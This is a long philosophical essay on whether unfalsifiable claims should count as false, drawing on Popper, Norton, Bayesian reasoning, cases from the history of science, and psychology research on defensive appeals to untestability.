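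Carroll adds that some versions of the multiverse can be tested from within our universe. In one popular model, new universes form like bubbles. If they form often enough, some should have collided with ours and left circular marks in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmologists have looked for these marks and used the results to set an upper limit on how often bubbles form. Carroll thinks it would be strange to call the model scientific if bubbles form often and unscientific if they form rarely.

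His main argument is that people can have evidence about things they can't see. He uses Bayes's theorem, which gives the probability of a theory T after someone has taken data D into account:

P(T|D) = P(D|T) × P(T) / P(D)

Here P(T) is the prior probability of the theory, and P(D|T) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the theory is true. P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the rival theories, and P(T|D) is the posterior probability of the theory.

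Carroll applies this to the cosmological constant, which measures the energy of empty space. Ellis and Silk put its value at 120 powers of ten below what quantum field theory predicts. Before 1998, many physicists expected to find a mechanism that made it exactly zero. But in 1987 Steven Weinberg argued that if the constant varied across a multiverse, we should expect to find a small, nonzero value. If it were too large, galaxies would never form and nobody would exist to measure it. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which is easiest to explain if the constant isn't zero. The likelihood of this result was nearly zero on the old view and fairly high on Weinberg's, so physicists rightly became more confident that there is a multiverse, even though they hadn't observed one.

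This is good evidence against a constant of exactly zero, but weaker evidence for a multiverse, because it also favours any other theory with a small nonzero constant. Ellis and Silk also object that if every possible value occurs somewhere in the multiverse, its supporters could have given the same explanation whatever astronomers had found. That isn't quite right, since some values should be much more common than others in regions where someone is alive to measure them. But supporters do need to say how common each value is, and they disagree about how to work this out.

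Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist, presses this point in a blog post also called *Beyond Falsifiability*. He thinks there is no definite multiverse theory to evaluate, whereas Carroll says the multiverse is merely hard to evaluate. Woit says that the bubble models that predict visible marks are wrong, because astronomers see no such marks, and that the other bubble models predict nothing anyone could see. He also argues that nobody knows the full range of possible universes in string theory, so nobody can say which are common. He takes the physicist Joseph Polchinski's calculation of a 94% probability for the multiverse as proof that such calculations are worthless.

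Evidence can count against a specific version of the multiverse. In 2024 Daniele Sorini, John Peacock and Lucas Lombriser modelled how many stars would form in universes with different values of the cosmological constant. They assumed, as Weinberg had, that all values in the relevant range are equally common across universes, and that more stars mean more observers. On those assumptions, only 0.5% of observers would find a value as small as ours or smaller. The simplest version of Weinberg's explanation therefore looks doubtful, though other versions might do better. A rule against studying untestable claims would have prevented this calculation.

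Defenders of the multiverse also say that it follows from theories physicists can test, as *Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with Cosmology* (2014) argues. Similarly, physicists trust what general relativity says about the inside of a black hole, which nobody can observe and report back on, because the theory has passed so many tests elsewhere. The strength of this argument depends on how well tested the underlying theory is. Many models of inflation, a burst of very rapid expansion in the early universe, predict other regions of space. But Woit points out that regions with different laws of physics also require string theory, which no experiment has confirmed.

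Richard Dawid, a philosopher and physicist, argues in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that people can have good reasons to trust string theory anyway, and he gives three. Physicists have looked hard for an alternative and not found one. The theory has turned out to explain things it wasn't designed to explain. And earlier theories in the same field with similar advantages, such as the standard model of particle physics, tended to succeed once experimenters could test them.

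Dawid later worked out the first of these reasons mathematically with Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger. Nobody knows how many satisfactory alternatives to a theory exist. If there are few, people are more likely to search without finding any, and the theory is also more likely to be right. A failed search therefore raises the probability that the theory is right, provided that the failure bears on the theory only through the number of alternatives. The proof doesn't establish the size of the increase, which could be tiny if the problem is so hard that people would probably have failed to find alternatives even if many existed.

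Ellis and Silk reply that we can't know that there are no alternatives, and that experiments have refuted many beautiful theories. Both points are true, but Dawid's argument requires only a change in a theory's probability. Part of the disagreement is about his phrase "non-empirical confirmation". Carroll explains that philosophers say something confirms a theory if it makes the theory even slightly more probable, whereas most people take the word to mean proof. He doesn't expect indirect reasoning to settle whether there is a multiverse, and thinks that in a hundred years physicists might still put the probability anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

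### Whether falsifiability separates science from non-science

Ellis, Silk and Hossenfelder all assume that testability separates science from non-science. The philosopher Larry Laudan rejected this in "The Demise of the Demarcation Problem" (1983). He pointed out that under Popper's criterion, a crank theory is scientific if its supporters make a claim that observation could refute, such as that the Earth is flat. Laudan thought people should ask what evidence there is for a claim instead of whether it is scientific.

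In 1982 a federal judge struck down an Arkansas law that required schools to teach creationism alongside evolution, partly on the grounds that creationism can't be falsified. Laudan rejected creationism too, but he thought the judge was wrong to call it untestable, because that ignored the best argument against it. Geologists had tested the creationist claims that the Earth was only a few thousand years old and that a worldwide flood had laid down most of its fossils, and had found both false.

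John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, made a similar case more recently in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* (2025). He gives the example of dowsers, who claim to find underground water with a stick. They make definite predictions, and in 1986 a German ministry paid for a test of 500 of them. Dowsing is falsifiable, and tests have repeatedly gone against it, but being falsifiable doesn't make it respectable science. Norton also shows how easily people could step outside science if falsifiability marked the boundary. The law that all electrons have spin one half is falsifiable but its denial isn't, so a physicist who wondered whether the law had an exception would have stopped doing science.

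Norton finds falsifiability useful as a warning sign. When nobody can say what would refute a claim, he thinks there may be little evidence for it, or its supporters may be dodging the evidence there is. He says theories of parallel universes that never affect ours have no empirical support, and he wouldn't call them responsible empirical science. But he thinks it's unfair to group them with stories about aliens building the pyramids, and suggests they may be speculations worth keeping in case someone finds a use for them.

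His examples from chemistry show why he would rather ask about evidence. Theories of atoms turned out to be right, though for most of their history they were untestable because atoms were too small to detect. The claim that somewhere there is an undiscovered element between nitrogen and oxygen in the periodic table is unfalsifiable, like other existential claims, but chemists are sure it is false because nitrogen atoms have seven protons and oxygen atoms have eight, which leaves no room for an element in between.

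## The view that the inference confuses testability with truth

Some critics of the inference from "unfalsifiable" to "false" say that people who make it confuse whether a claim can be tested with whether it is true. Testability depends on which observations could bear on the claim and, in practice, on where people are and what instruments they have, while truth depends on what the world is like. For example, a new telescope can make a claim about a distant star testable without changing whether the claim is true.

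A claim can also stop being testable while remaining true. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, cosmologists expect that in about 100 billion years every galaxy outside our local group will have faded from view. The local group, a few dozen galaxies held together by gravity, will probably have merged into one. Astronomers living then would see only that galaxy and could not test the claim that billions of others exist, but the claim would still be true.

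### Whether it is a category mistake

Critics often call the inference a category error, or category mistake. The term comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *Descartes' myth* (1949), which describes a foreigner who visits Oxford, sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories, and then asks where the University is. He thinks the University is another institution alongside them, when it is only the way they are organised. Ryle thought that followers of Descartes made the same kind of mistake when they treated the mind as a ghostly second thing inside the body.

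Ryle also says that being able to sensibly join two terms with "and" is a sign that they belong to the same category. Someone can buy a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, but not a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves. By this standard the inference isn't a category mistake, because it makes sense to call a claim unfalsifiable and false, or unfalsifiable and true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* uses "The number two is blue" as its standard example and notes that "The number two isn't blue" sounds just as odd. Ryle thought such sentences were meaningless, and most philosophers of the 1940s and 1950s agreed, though W. V. Quine dismissed this view as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". But "There are no extraterrestrials" and its denial are both meaningful, so someone who concludes that there are none because the opposite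 claim is unfalsifiable isn't talking nonsense.

It is more accurate to call the inference invalid than to call it a category mistake. An invalid inference can have a true premise and a false conclusion, as when someone concludes that a letter contains bad news because nobody has opened it. The distinction matters because an invalid inference can still be a useful guide. If people tend to leave letters unopened when they expect bad news, an unopened letter is some evidence of bad news. There could be no such evidence for a category mistake, such as the claim that the number two is blue.

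### One black swan

An inference is invalid if there is even one case where its premise is true and its conclusion is false. "A black swan exists" is such a case, because it is unfalsifiable, like other existential claims, but true. Dutch sailors found black swans in what is now Western Australia in 1697. The swans already lived there before then, so the claim was true even when Europeans thought it was false.

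Black swans existed before the sailors saw them, so a defender of the inference can't rescue it by saying that an unfalsifiable claim counts as false until someone verifies it. If "counts as false" means only that people should act as if the claim were false, the defender is giving advice about how to act and no longer arguing that unfalsifiability implies falsity.

Many true claims besides the one about black swans are unfalsifiable. If there is a bicycle in the hall, then "A bicycle exists" is true, and it is unfalsifiable for the same reason as the claim about swans. For any description, such as "bicycle", "star" or "person", the claim that something fits it, somewhere and at some time, is unfalsifiable. If every unfalsifiable claim were false, nothing would fit any description, and so nothing would exist.

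### Claims and their denials

Another argument against the inference is that it leads to a contradiction when a claim and its denial are both unfalsifiable, as with the undetectable dragon. Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, gives a more serious example while arguing against the opposite mistake of thinking that a theory is true because nobody can refute it. He took both determinism and its denial, indeterminism, to be irrefutable. Exactly one of them is true, so being irrefutable doesn't make a theory true or false.

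The argument requires a claim and its denial, because two claims that are merely incompatible can both be false. "The world is my dream" and "The world is your dream" are incompatible and equally hard to refute, but both are false if the world is nobody's dream.

The argument therefore works for some observationally equivalent hypotheses, such as those about the coffee cup. The cup on your desk is either the one you had yesterday or a different one. If the replacement would be a perfect duplicate, no observation favours either answer. Someone who rejected every claim that observation can't settle would reject both answers and be wrong about one.

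The argument doesn't work for existential claims, because an unfalsifiable claim can have a falsifiable denial, as the two swan claims show. A rule against unfalsifiable claims would count only "A non-white swan exists" as false, so it would produce no contradiction. "Someone will build AGI at some time" and "Extraterrestrials exist somewhere" have the same form, so it is a mistake to defend them by saying that their denials are equally untestable.

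Some pairs of existential claims are still a problem for the inference. One example is "Somewhere, at some time, there is a sheep with an even number of hairs" and the same claim about an odd number. Both are unfalsifiable, and presumably nobody has verified either by counting. If all unverified existential claims were false, both would be false. But sheep exist, and each one has either an even or an odd number of hairs, so at least one of the claims is true. A defender could make an exception for claims we have other good reasons to believe, but then those reasons, rather than testability, would determine what people should think.

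### What well-tested theories imply

"Everyone dies before the age of 150" is falsifiable, since a single person aged 151 would refute it. It is also well supported, because the oldest person on record died at 122. It implies that everyone dies at some time, which is unfalsifiable because a living person, however old, may still die later.

Suppose someone argues that "Everyone dies at some time" is false because it is unfalsifiable. If it is false, at least one person never dies, so it is also false that everyone dies before the age of 150. They would have refuted a well-supported claim about human beings without examining any of them. They could refute any tested theory T that implies an unfalsifiable claim C in the same way, because if C is false, T must be false too.

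In Popper's example, a visit to the British Museum could refute the claim that a sea serpent is on view there now, but not the implied claim that a sea serpent exists. Popper adds that a testable statement T can imply a statement C that is not itself testable. C may say much less than T, which leaves fewer ways for an observation to contradict it. Saying less also gives C fewer ways to be false, and C must be at least as probable as T because it is true whenever T is.

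Claims about galaxies too far away for us ever to see are supported more loosely. Cosmologists assume the cosmological principle, that the universe is roughly the same everywhere on a large enough scale. They combine this with general relativity to build their models, and the models that fit their observations contain galaxies beyond our horizon.

Norton points out that if space is infinite, the cosmological principle is itself unfalsifiable, because someone can always say that an irregularity will average out over a larger region. He still thinks the principle is good science. Because one of its assumptions is unfalsifiable, the argument for unseen galaxies is less secure than the argument that everyone dies. But it would be strange if galaxies stopped exactly at our horizon, which marks only how far we can see from here. Someone in another galaxy would have a different horizon.

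### How Popper judged irrefutable theories

People who make the inference often have Popper in mind, and he did call some irrefutable theories false. In a chapter on philosophical theories, he lists five that he is convinced are both irrefutable and false. One is determinism, and another is idealism, which he sums up as "The world is my dream". The other three are claims about the world as it is in itself, apart from how it appears to us: that we can know it through irrational experience, that it is will, and that it is nothingness.

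Popper realised that this would sound odd coming from a rationalist, who might seem obliged to refute a theory before calling it false. He answered by comparing several existential claims, including one that there is a chemical compound that cures cancer without ill effects, and another that there is a Latin formula that cures all diseases when pronounced in the proper ritual manner. Nobody could try every formula with every pronunciation, so the second claim is irrefutable. But Popper thinks we are justified in believing it false, because everything we know about diseases is evidence against it. He does not say this of the cancer cure, though that claim is just as irrefutable. The two claims differ in how well they fit what people know about chemistry, medicine and magic.

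Philosophical theories are harder to judge in this way, since what we know about diseases or chemistry rarely bears on them. Popper suggests treating such a theory as an attempt to solve a problem. We can ask whether it solves the problem, whether a rival solves it better, and whether it conflicts with theories needed to solve other problems. Hume, for example, reluctantly accepted idealism because he believed all knowledge comes from sense impressions and the associations between remembered images. Popper thinks this is a poor account of how people learn, and that better accounts don't lead to idealism.

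Popper says something similar about Immanuel Kant, who accepted determinism for the physical world because he thought it followed from Newton's theory. Popper has no doubt that Kant would have given up determinism if someone had proved to him that it doesn't follow, although logic would not have forced him to.

This method can show that a philosopher had bad reasons for a theory, but that doesn't make the theory false. A mathematician who finds a mistake in a proof hasn't refuted the theorem. Even if Kant was wrong about what follows from Newton's theory, the future may still be fixed. Popper accepts that no solution to a philosophical problem is final. His method shows that people can argue sensibly about irrefutable theories, and anyone can ask a critic who calls one false for an argument of this kind.

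### The formula that summons the Devil

In an appendix to a later chapter, Popper discusses the claim that there is a sequence of Latin couplets such that, if someone pronounces it in the right way at a certain time and place, the Devil immediately appears. He calls this claim "presumably false", and makes it definite by describing the Devil as a man-like creature with two small horns and one cloven hoof. Anyone who saw the Devil appear in this way would have verified the claim, but no number of failed recitals could refute it.

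Some of Popper's positivist friends told him that the claim was empirical and false. He agreed that it was false but denied that it was empirical, because no observation could show that it was false. He thought that people who called it empirical would have every reason to believe it, because it would be almost certain on Rudolf Carnap's theory of probability.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that there are N occasions on which a formula might work, and that on each of them it has the same small probability p of working, regardless of what happens on the others. The probability that it works at least once is:

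1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million and N is ten million, the result is about 0.99995. As long as p is greater than zero, the result approaches 1 as N increases. In an infinite universe, almost any existential claim would seem nearly certain.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the occasions are independent. If magic doesn't work at all, reciting more formulas on more planets won't make one work. If the probability that magic works anywhere is one in a billion, the probability of Popper's claim can't be more than one in a billion, however large the universe is, leaving aside flukes in which a horned creature happens to turn up just after the recital. An unfalsifiable existential claim can therefore be very improbable, but we can only tell by examining what would make it true.

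Popper wouldn't have put it this way, because he denied that evidence makes theories probable. He argued that even the best scientific theories have a probability of zero, and that scientists should instead value them for surviving severe tests. So he had to reject the Devil formula on grounds other than observation. But this is in tension with what he says about the healing formula, since most of what we know about diseases comes from observing sick people.

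Norton's example of an undiscovered element between nitrogen and oxygen suggests a simpler explanation. The evidence for atomic physics is also evidence against such an element, so there can be strong empirical evidence against an unfalsifiable claim. Norton's account fits the healing formula better than Popper's does, but neither Norton nor Popper rejects a claim merely because it is unfalsifiable.

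### Untestable claims that turned out to be true

Some claims that were once untestable, such as Copernicus's theory, have turned out to be true. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearer stars should seem to move back and forth against the more distant ones over a year. This effect is called parallax, and you can see it by holding up a finger and looking at it with one eye and then the other. Sixteenth-century astronomers couldn't detect any parallax in the stars. Copernicus argued that the stars were much farther away than people had thought.

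The philosopher J. C. Lester defends Copernicus in *Falsificationism Unfalsified*, though Copernicus's explanation may sound like the one the owner of Sagan's dragon gives for the lack of footprints in the flour. Nobody knew how far away the stars were, Lester argues, so preferring the smaller distance just because someone had suggested it first would have been arbitrary. He describes the theory that the Earth moves and the theory that it stands still as both untestable on the points where they differed.

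In 1838 the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel measured the parallax of the star 61 Cygni as about a third of an arcsecond, roughly the angle a coin covers from ten miles away. Lester thinks that if better instruments had still found nothing, it would have been reasonable for Copernicus to claim that the stars were ten times farther away still. Copernicus would have been right, since even the nearest star is more than 200,000 times as far away as the Sun. Unlike the dragon's owner, he could say what better instruments should eventually show, because stars at any given distance would have a definite parallax.

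The French philosopher Auguste Comte made the opposite mistake when he wrote in 1835 that people would never be able to study the chemical composition of the stars. About two years after his death in 1857, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen worked out how to identify chemical elements from the light they emit or absorb. Each element has its own pattern of lines in the spectrum, so a star's light shows what its outer layers are made of. Comte had said only that nobody could test claims about the chemistry of stars, not that the claims were false.

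Physicists had similar doubts about the neutrino. When certain atomic nuclei decay, some of the energy seems to disappear. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle carries it away. Four years later Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that such a particle could pass through about a thousand light years of solid matter, and concluded that there was no practical way to observe it. But if there are enough of these particles, a few will interact with matter. Nuclear reactors later produced neutrinos in enormous numbers, and in 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines announced that they had detected some.

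People have also rejected claims because of their associations. Galileo rejected the theory that the Moon causes the tides, and Popper thinks he did so because it resembled the astrologers' belief that heavenly bodies influence events on Earth. The theory did come from astrology, but Newton's theory of gravity showed that it was right.

These cases show that untestable claims aren't always false, but they are a poor guide to how often such claims are true. Historians of science write about the neutrino, while many untestable guesses that came to nothing are forgotten. The famous cases also involve untestable claims that turned out to be false. Until someone could detect the Earth's motion, the claim that it stands still was as untestable as the claim that it moves. Niels Bohr's rival explanation for the missing energy, that energy isn't always conserved in these decays, was wrong.

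To estimate how often untestable claims are true, someone would have to list them before anyone knew the answers, wait for tests to become possible, and count the true ones. That count would still leave out the claims that remained untestable, which might be true more or less often than the others.

### The people in the bunker

Vojta Kovařík, who was interested in claims that AI could cause human extinction, asked for clear examples of things we now know to be true that would have been impossible to test in other circumstances. His best example was a group of people who have spent their whole lives in an underground bunker and know nothing of the outside world. They would probably believe that things just fall down. Newton's theory says that all objects attract one another, but nothing in the bunker seems to attract anything else. To them, the theory would look stranger and more complicated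 than their own and would seem to make no prediction they could check, but it would still be a good account of gravity.

One reader objected that the people in the bunker could test Newton's theory by repeating an experiment that Henry Cavendish published in 1798. Cavendish hung a wooden rod from a thin wire, with a small lead ball at each end, and put much larger lead balls near the small ones. The small balls moved slightly towards the large ones, twisting the wire. He had to keep people and draughts away from the apparatus, so a bunker would be quite a good place for it. The reader thought the inhabitants' main problem would be that they lacked the idea that objects might attract one another.

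Kovařík accepted that this partly spoils the example, though he said a sceptic in the bunker could probably find another explanation for the twisting wire. The objection may also be a reason for caution about calling a claim untestable, since people may say that no test is possible when they have only failed to think of one. Another reader suggested keeping a separate category for hypotheses that nobody knows how to test but that nobody has thought about very hard.

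Kovařík's other examples also had problems. Eating too much sugar was already unhealthy when people got their sugar mostly from fruit, but people could have tested this by collecting sugar cane. It is hard to find a true claim that people couldn't have tested even with great effort, partly because most claims we know to be true are ones that someone found a way to test.

Several readers told Kovařík that a claim can be unfalsifiable without being false. One said a claim is suspicious when its supporters are very confident of it but nobody can test it in practice. Kovařík agreed, and decided he should have asked when it is wrong to treat unfalsifiability as evidence against a claim. He thought treating it this way often makes sense as a defence against conspiracy theories and wishful thinking, but that many scientists go too far and ignore any claim they consider unfalsifiable.

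## When being untestable counts as evidence against a claim

One can share the suspicion that Kovařík's readers felt without treating untestable claims as false. Being untestable never proves a claim false, but it is sometimes evidence against it, just as smoke makes a fire more likely without proving there is one. How strong that evidence is depends on why nobody can test the claim.

Bayes's theorem, which Carroll applied to the multiverse, makes this more precise. If one writes out the theorem for a hypothesis H and again for a rival K, and divides the first equation by the second, the probability of the evidence E cancels out:

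P(H|E) / P(K|E) = P(H) / P(K) × P(E|H) / P(E|K)

The left side gives the odds of H against K after taking E into account. The right side is the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable E is under each hypothesis. If H and K start out equally probable and E is three times as likely under H as under K, the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of H. K can simply be the claim that H is false.

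To use the rule, we have to specify the evidence, and "nobody can test this" can describe several different situations. The examples below use invented numbers to illustrate the arithmetic.

### Rivals that predict the same observations

Suppose someone shuffles a pack of cards, deals one card face down, and burns the whole pack without looking at it. The ashes look the same whether or not the card was an ace, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 12 to 1 against an ace.

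Suppose a card drawn at random from a standard deck burns before anyone looks at it. Nobody can now test whether it was an ace, but it is twelve times as likely that it wasn't. The fire didn't make an ace any less probable than it was when anyone could have turned the card over.

When two hypotheses are observationally equivalent, which one is more probable depends entirely on the prior odds. The odds for the card come from counting the aces in a pack. The odds for the coffee cup that someone may have replaced in the night come from knowing that people don't make perfect duplicates of cups. It is much less clear where to get prior odds for hypotheses about what our whole world is, and people who disagree about them can't settle the matter by experiment.

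### What vagueness costs

Ten horses are about to race. One tipster gives Bluebell a 90% chance of winning and divides the other 10% equally among the remaining nine horses, about 1.1% each. Another tipster gives every horse a 10% chance. If Bluebell wins, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1 in favour of the first tipster's theory. If any other horse wins, the ratio is 9 to 1 in favour of the second tipster's.

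Before the race, the vagueness of the second theory is no evidence against it. It becomes a disadvantage only if a sharper rival turns out to be right. If Bluebell won five races in a row against the same horses, the odds would shift towards the sharp theory by a factor of 9⁵, or about 59,000. But for ten balls in a fair lottery machine, the vague theory would be true, and anyone who gave one ball a 90% chance would usually see a different ball come out.

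Unlike the second tipster, who commits himself to definite probabilities, a fortune-teller might explain after every race that her theory had led her to expect that very winner. She can't have given each of the ten horses a 90% chance, because her probabilities would add up to 9 and they have to add up to 1. A theory that fits every possible winner equally well can give each only a 10% chance, so it deserves no more credit than the second tipster's. Popper disliked such after-the-fact explanations in psychoanalysis, and critics have accused Yudkowsky and Soares of similar ones.

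### Why saying less doesn't make a claim improbable

Popper showed that when one claim merely says less than another, it is at least as probable, so the horse race doesn't show that vague claims are improbable in general. He compared forecasts of rain on Friday, fine weather on Saturday, and both. The combined forecast says more than either part, but it can't be more probable than either, because it fails if either part fails.

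For example, if the chance of rain on Friday is 0.4, the chance of a fine Saturday is 0.5, and the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.2. Popper suggested measuring a statement's content, or how informative it is, as 1 minus its probability. The combined forecast then has a content of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the Friday forecast and 0.5 for the Saturday forecast.

Popper used this to argue that scientists can't be aiming at high probability. If they were, they would do best to say as little as possible. They want theories that say a lot, and such theories are improbable before anyone tests them. Bayesians think evidence can later make a theory probable, which Popper denied, but they agree with him that theories that say more start out less probable.

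So a claim can't be improbable just because it says little, though it may be improbable for another reason, as Popper's magic formulas are.

This is consistent with the horse race because the two tipsters disagree. "Some horse will win" follows from "Bluebell will win", so it must be at least as probable. But "Every horse has an equal chance" contradicts "Bluebell has a 90% chance", and the result of the race can favour either. Someone who objects that a claim is vague therefore needs to say whether it is a weaker version of some definite claim or a rival to it.

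### Failed searches

People often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. As a general rule this is wrong. Suppose you have lost a ring, and you think there is a 50% chance that you dropped it in the garden. If it is there, it is equally likely to be anywhere. You search a fifth of the garden with a metal detector that never misses, so you have a 20% chance of finding the ring if it is in the garden. You find nothing. The likelihood of that is 0.8 if the ring is in the garden and 1 if it isn't, so the probability that it is there becomes:

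(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

If the detector's battery was flat, you were certain to find nothing, whether or not the ring was there. Both likelihoods are then 1, and the probability stays at 0.5. Likewise, failing to find evidence for a claim that no search could confirm doesn't count against the claim.

The fall from 0.5 to 0.44 balances the rise you would have seen if you had found the ring. You started with a 10% chance of finding it, which would have raised the probability to 1, and a 90% chance of finding nothing, which lowers it to 0.44. The average, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.44, is 0.5 after rounding, the probability you began with. So if finding something would be evidence for a claim, failing to find it must be evidence against the claim, though it may be very weak evidence.

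Searching further fifths of the garden lowers the probability to 0.38, 0.29, 0.17 and finally zero. Searching the same fifth again doesn't change it. An existential claim with no limits is like a garden without a fence, because no amount of searching can bring its probability to zero. Failed searches can still lower the probability, but for extraterrestrials the size of the drop depends on how much astronomers have been able to search.

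Psychologists have a similar problem when they repeat an experiment and don't find the original effect. Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, use Bayesian reasoning to assess how such a failure should change people's confidence in the effect. They stress the other assumptions behind a test. If the second team gave its participants different instructions, its failure may be little or no evidence against the original effect.

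One can also search for arguments. If an expert spends years collecting the best arguments for a claim and all of them are weak, that is some evidence against the claim, provided there would probably have been better arguments if it were true. Before the telescope was invented, nobody could have given a good argument that Jupiter has moons, so the lack of one was no reason to think it had none. When people say they disbelieve something because the evidence isn't convincing, they often mean something different, that it seemed improbable to them from the start and nothing has changed their minds.

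### The way people put their claims

Someone selling a used car says it has a good soul but doesn't mention the mileage. Most buyers would be suspicious, and Bayes's rule shows how they could be right. Suppose people put 10% of their true claims and 40% of their false ones in a form that nobody can test. The likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.4, so an untestable form counts 4 to 1 against a claim. A buyer who would otherwise have given the claim a probability of 0.5 should now give it 0.2.

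Being untestable stops counting as evidence against a claim once we know that the subject matter explains why it can't be tested. Almost any claim about what the last *Tyrannosaurus* ate on the day it died is untestable. If 99% of the true claims and 99% of the false ones are untestable, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a palaeontologist who makes such a claim has given us no reason for suspicion. The car seller has given us a reason, because he could easily have told the buyer something that a mechanic could check.

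A ratio of 4 to 1 could arise without anyone being evasive. Suppose there are 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and 10 in each group are untestable. People refute 75 of the 90 testable false claims, and everyone forgets them. That leaves 100 true claims, of which 10% are untestable, and 25 false ones, of which 40% are untestable.

Among the claims still in circulation, false ones are now four times as likely as true ones to be untestable, so being untestable counts 4 to 1 against a claim. But claims in circulation are also four times as likely to be true as false, so the two factors cancel and an untestable claim has even odds of being true. There are 10 true untestable claims and 10 false ones, as there were before the testing began. The testable claims that survived have improved to 90 true and 15 false, or 6 to 1. In this example, an untestable claim is less probable than one that has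 passed a test, but no less probable than it was before.

Untestability counts against a claim in a stronger sense only if false claims are more likely than true ones to be put in an untestable form. This could happen if people choose untestable wording when they are wrong or fear that they might be. Psychologists have studied something close to this.

### Beliefs under threat

Justin Friesen, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay report four experiments in *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability* (2015). They propose that people benefit from making parts of their religious and political beliefs untestable, because doing so lets people hold those beliefs with more conviction and protects the beliefs from unwelcome facts.

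In one of two experiments on conviction, 103 people read a news story about science and God. According to Patheos' *Why are unfalsifiable beliefs so attractive?* (2014), the story quoted an MIT physicist the researchers had invented. In one version he said science would probably never discover whether the supernatural exists, and in the other he said it might eventually be able to test whether God exists. Highly religious participants reported stronger beliefs, such as that God was looking out for them, if they had read that the question was untestable. Moderately religious participants showed no such effect.

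The researchers compared these two versions only with each other, so it isn't clear whether untestability strengthened people's faith or the prospect of a test weakened it. Fradera (2015) gives the second interpretation in *When our beliefs are threatened by facts, we turn to unfalsifiable justifications*, describing believers as wavering when they heard that science might settle the question.

In the other experiment on conviction, 179 Americans rated Barack Obama, then president, on five measures such as job creation. The researchers reminded about half of them that people could check some of these measures against data. According to Campbell and Friesen in Scientific American's *Why People "Fly from Facts"*, the reminder made the ratings by Obama's supporters and opponents about 40% less polarised. Friesen adds that most of the change came from opponents softening their criticism.

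The remaining experiments tested whether people turn to untestable reasons when facts threaten their beliefs. The researchers gave 117 religious participants an article about the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. Some read that the discovery undermined religion, and others read a version that didn't threaten it. All the participants then rated how important each of ten reasons for believing in God was to them. According to the website Science on Religion, seven of the reasons were untestable or hard to test, such as "Living a moral life would be impossible without God". The other three appealed to evidence, such as archaeological finds.

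Highly religious participants gave more weight to the untestable reasons after reading the threatening article. Science on Religion reports that their ratings of the testable reasons didn't change, while Patheos reports that those rose too, but by less.

For the last experiment, the researchers recruited 174 Americans who supported or opposed same-sex marriage. Some read that children of same-sex couples did worse than other children, and others read that they did just as well. People on both sides were more likely to call the issue a matter of moral opinion when the supposed findings went against their position, and a matter of fact when the findings supported it.

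These experiments are better evidence that people use untestability defensively than that untestable claims tend to be false. The researchers gave opposite findings about children to different participants, and both sides retreated to untestable claims when the findings were unwelcome, so people whose view of the facts was correct would have retreated too. Outside the laboratory, people who are wrong probably meet unwelcome facts more often than people who are right, so a retreat would be some evidence of error, but the experiments didn't measure this. Whether same-sex marriage should be legal is also partly a moral question, so participants who said so may have been right, even if saying it was convenient for them.

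According to Patheos, Friesen and his colleagues acknowledged another explanation for the result about religion. A religion's central beliefs may happen to be untestable, and people under threat may cling to whatever is central. The experiments on politics make this less likely to fully explain the result. But people may also have different standards for different subjects. Metz, Liquin and Lombrozo (2023) discuss the possibility that people disagree about what beliefs should be based on as well as about what is true. Someone who says their faith doesn't depend on archaeology isn't making an excuse if they never thought it did.

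No direct replication of the four experiments seems to have been published. The closest support comes from studies of a related reaction, which the psychologist Geoffrey Munro called the "scientific impotence excuse" in 2010. He gave people summaries of research on whether homosexuality is linked to mental illness. As The Psychologist reports, people whose beliefs the research threatened were more likely to say that science couldn't answer the question, and to say the same about unrelated topics, including herbal supplements and astrology.

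Rosman, Kerwer and colleagues (2021), in *Person- and Situation-Specific Factors in Discounting Science via Scientific Impotence Excuses*, repeated the main part of this with a different topic, after publicly registering their predictions. They analysed answers from 901 people in Germany. About half believed acupuncture is better than massage for back pain, and the rest had no opinion. Everyone read short descriptions of eight invented studies comparing the two treatments. All eight favoured acupuncture for some participants and massage for others, while the remaining participants read an even split. The researchers reversed a study's result by swapping only the words "acupuncture" and "massage".

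Participants then rated, on a six-point scale, how much they agreed that, for example, scientific methods can't investigate the question. Believers in acupuncture averaged 3.08 if the studies had contradicted their belief and 2.68 if the studies had supported it. The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small to medium. On average, even believers who had read eight unfavourable studies leaned slightly towards the view that science could answer the question.

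Mixed evidence had a larger effect. People with no opinion averaged 3.76 after reading conflicting studies, compared with about 2.9 after reading studies that agreed. They had no belief about acupuncture to protect, so they presumably called the question unanswerable because the studies had confused them. So a person who says something can't be tested may be making an honest mistake about what research can do.

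Munro also found that doubts about science spread to unrelated questions, but Rosman and colleagues mention that a later study of a different topic did not find this effect. People who make the excuse don't necessarily ignore the evidence. In *The scientific impotence excuse in education*, trainee teachers partly dismissed research that contradicted their beliefs but still adjusted those beliefs to fit it.

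### Strategies that shield beliefs from criticism

Many belief systems already include some of these defences, so people don't have to invent them. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman classify them in *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*. In their terms, an immunizing strategy is an argument that supporters add from outside to protect a belief system, while an epistemic defence mechanism is part of the belief system itself.

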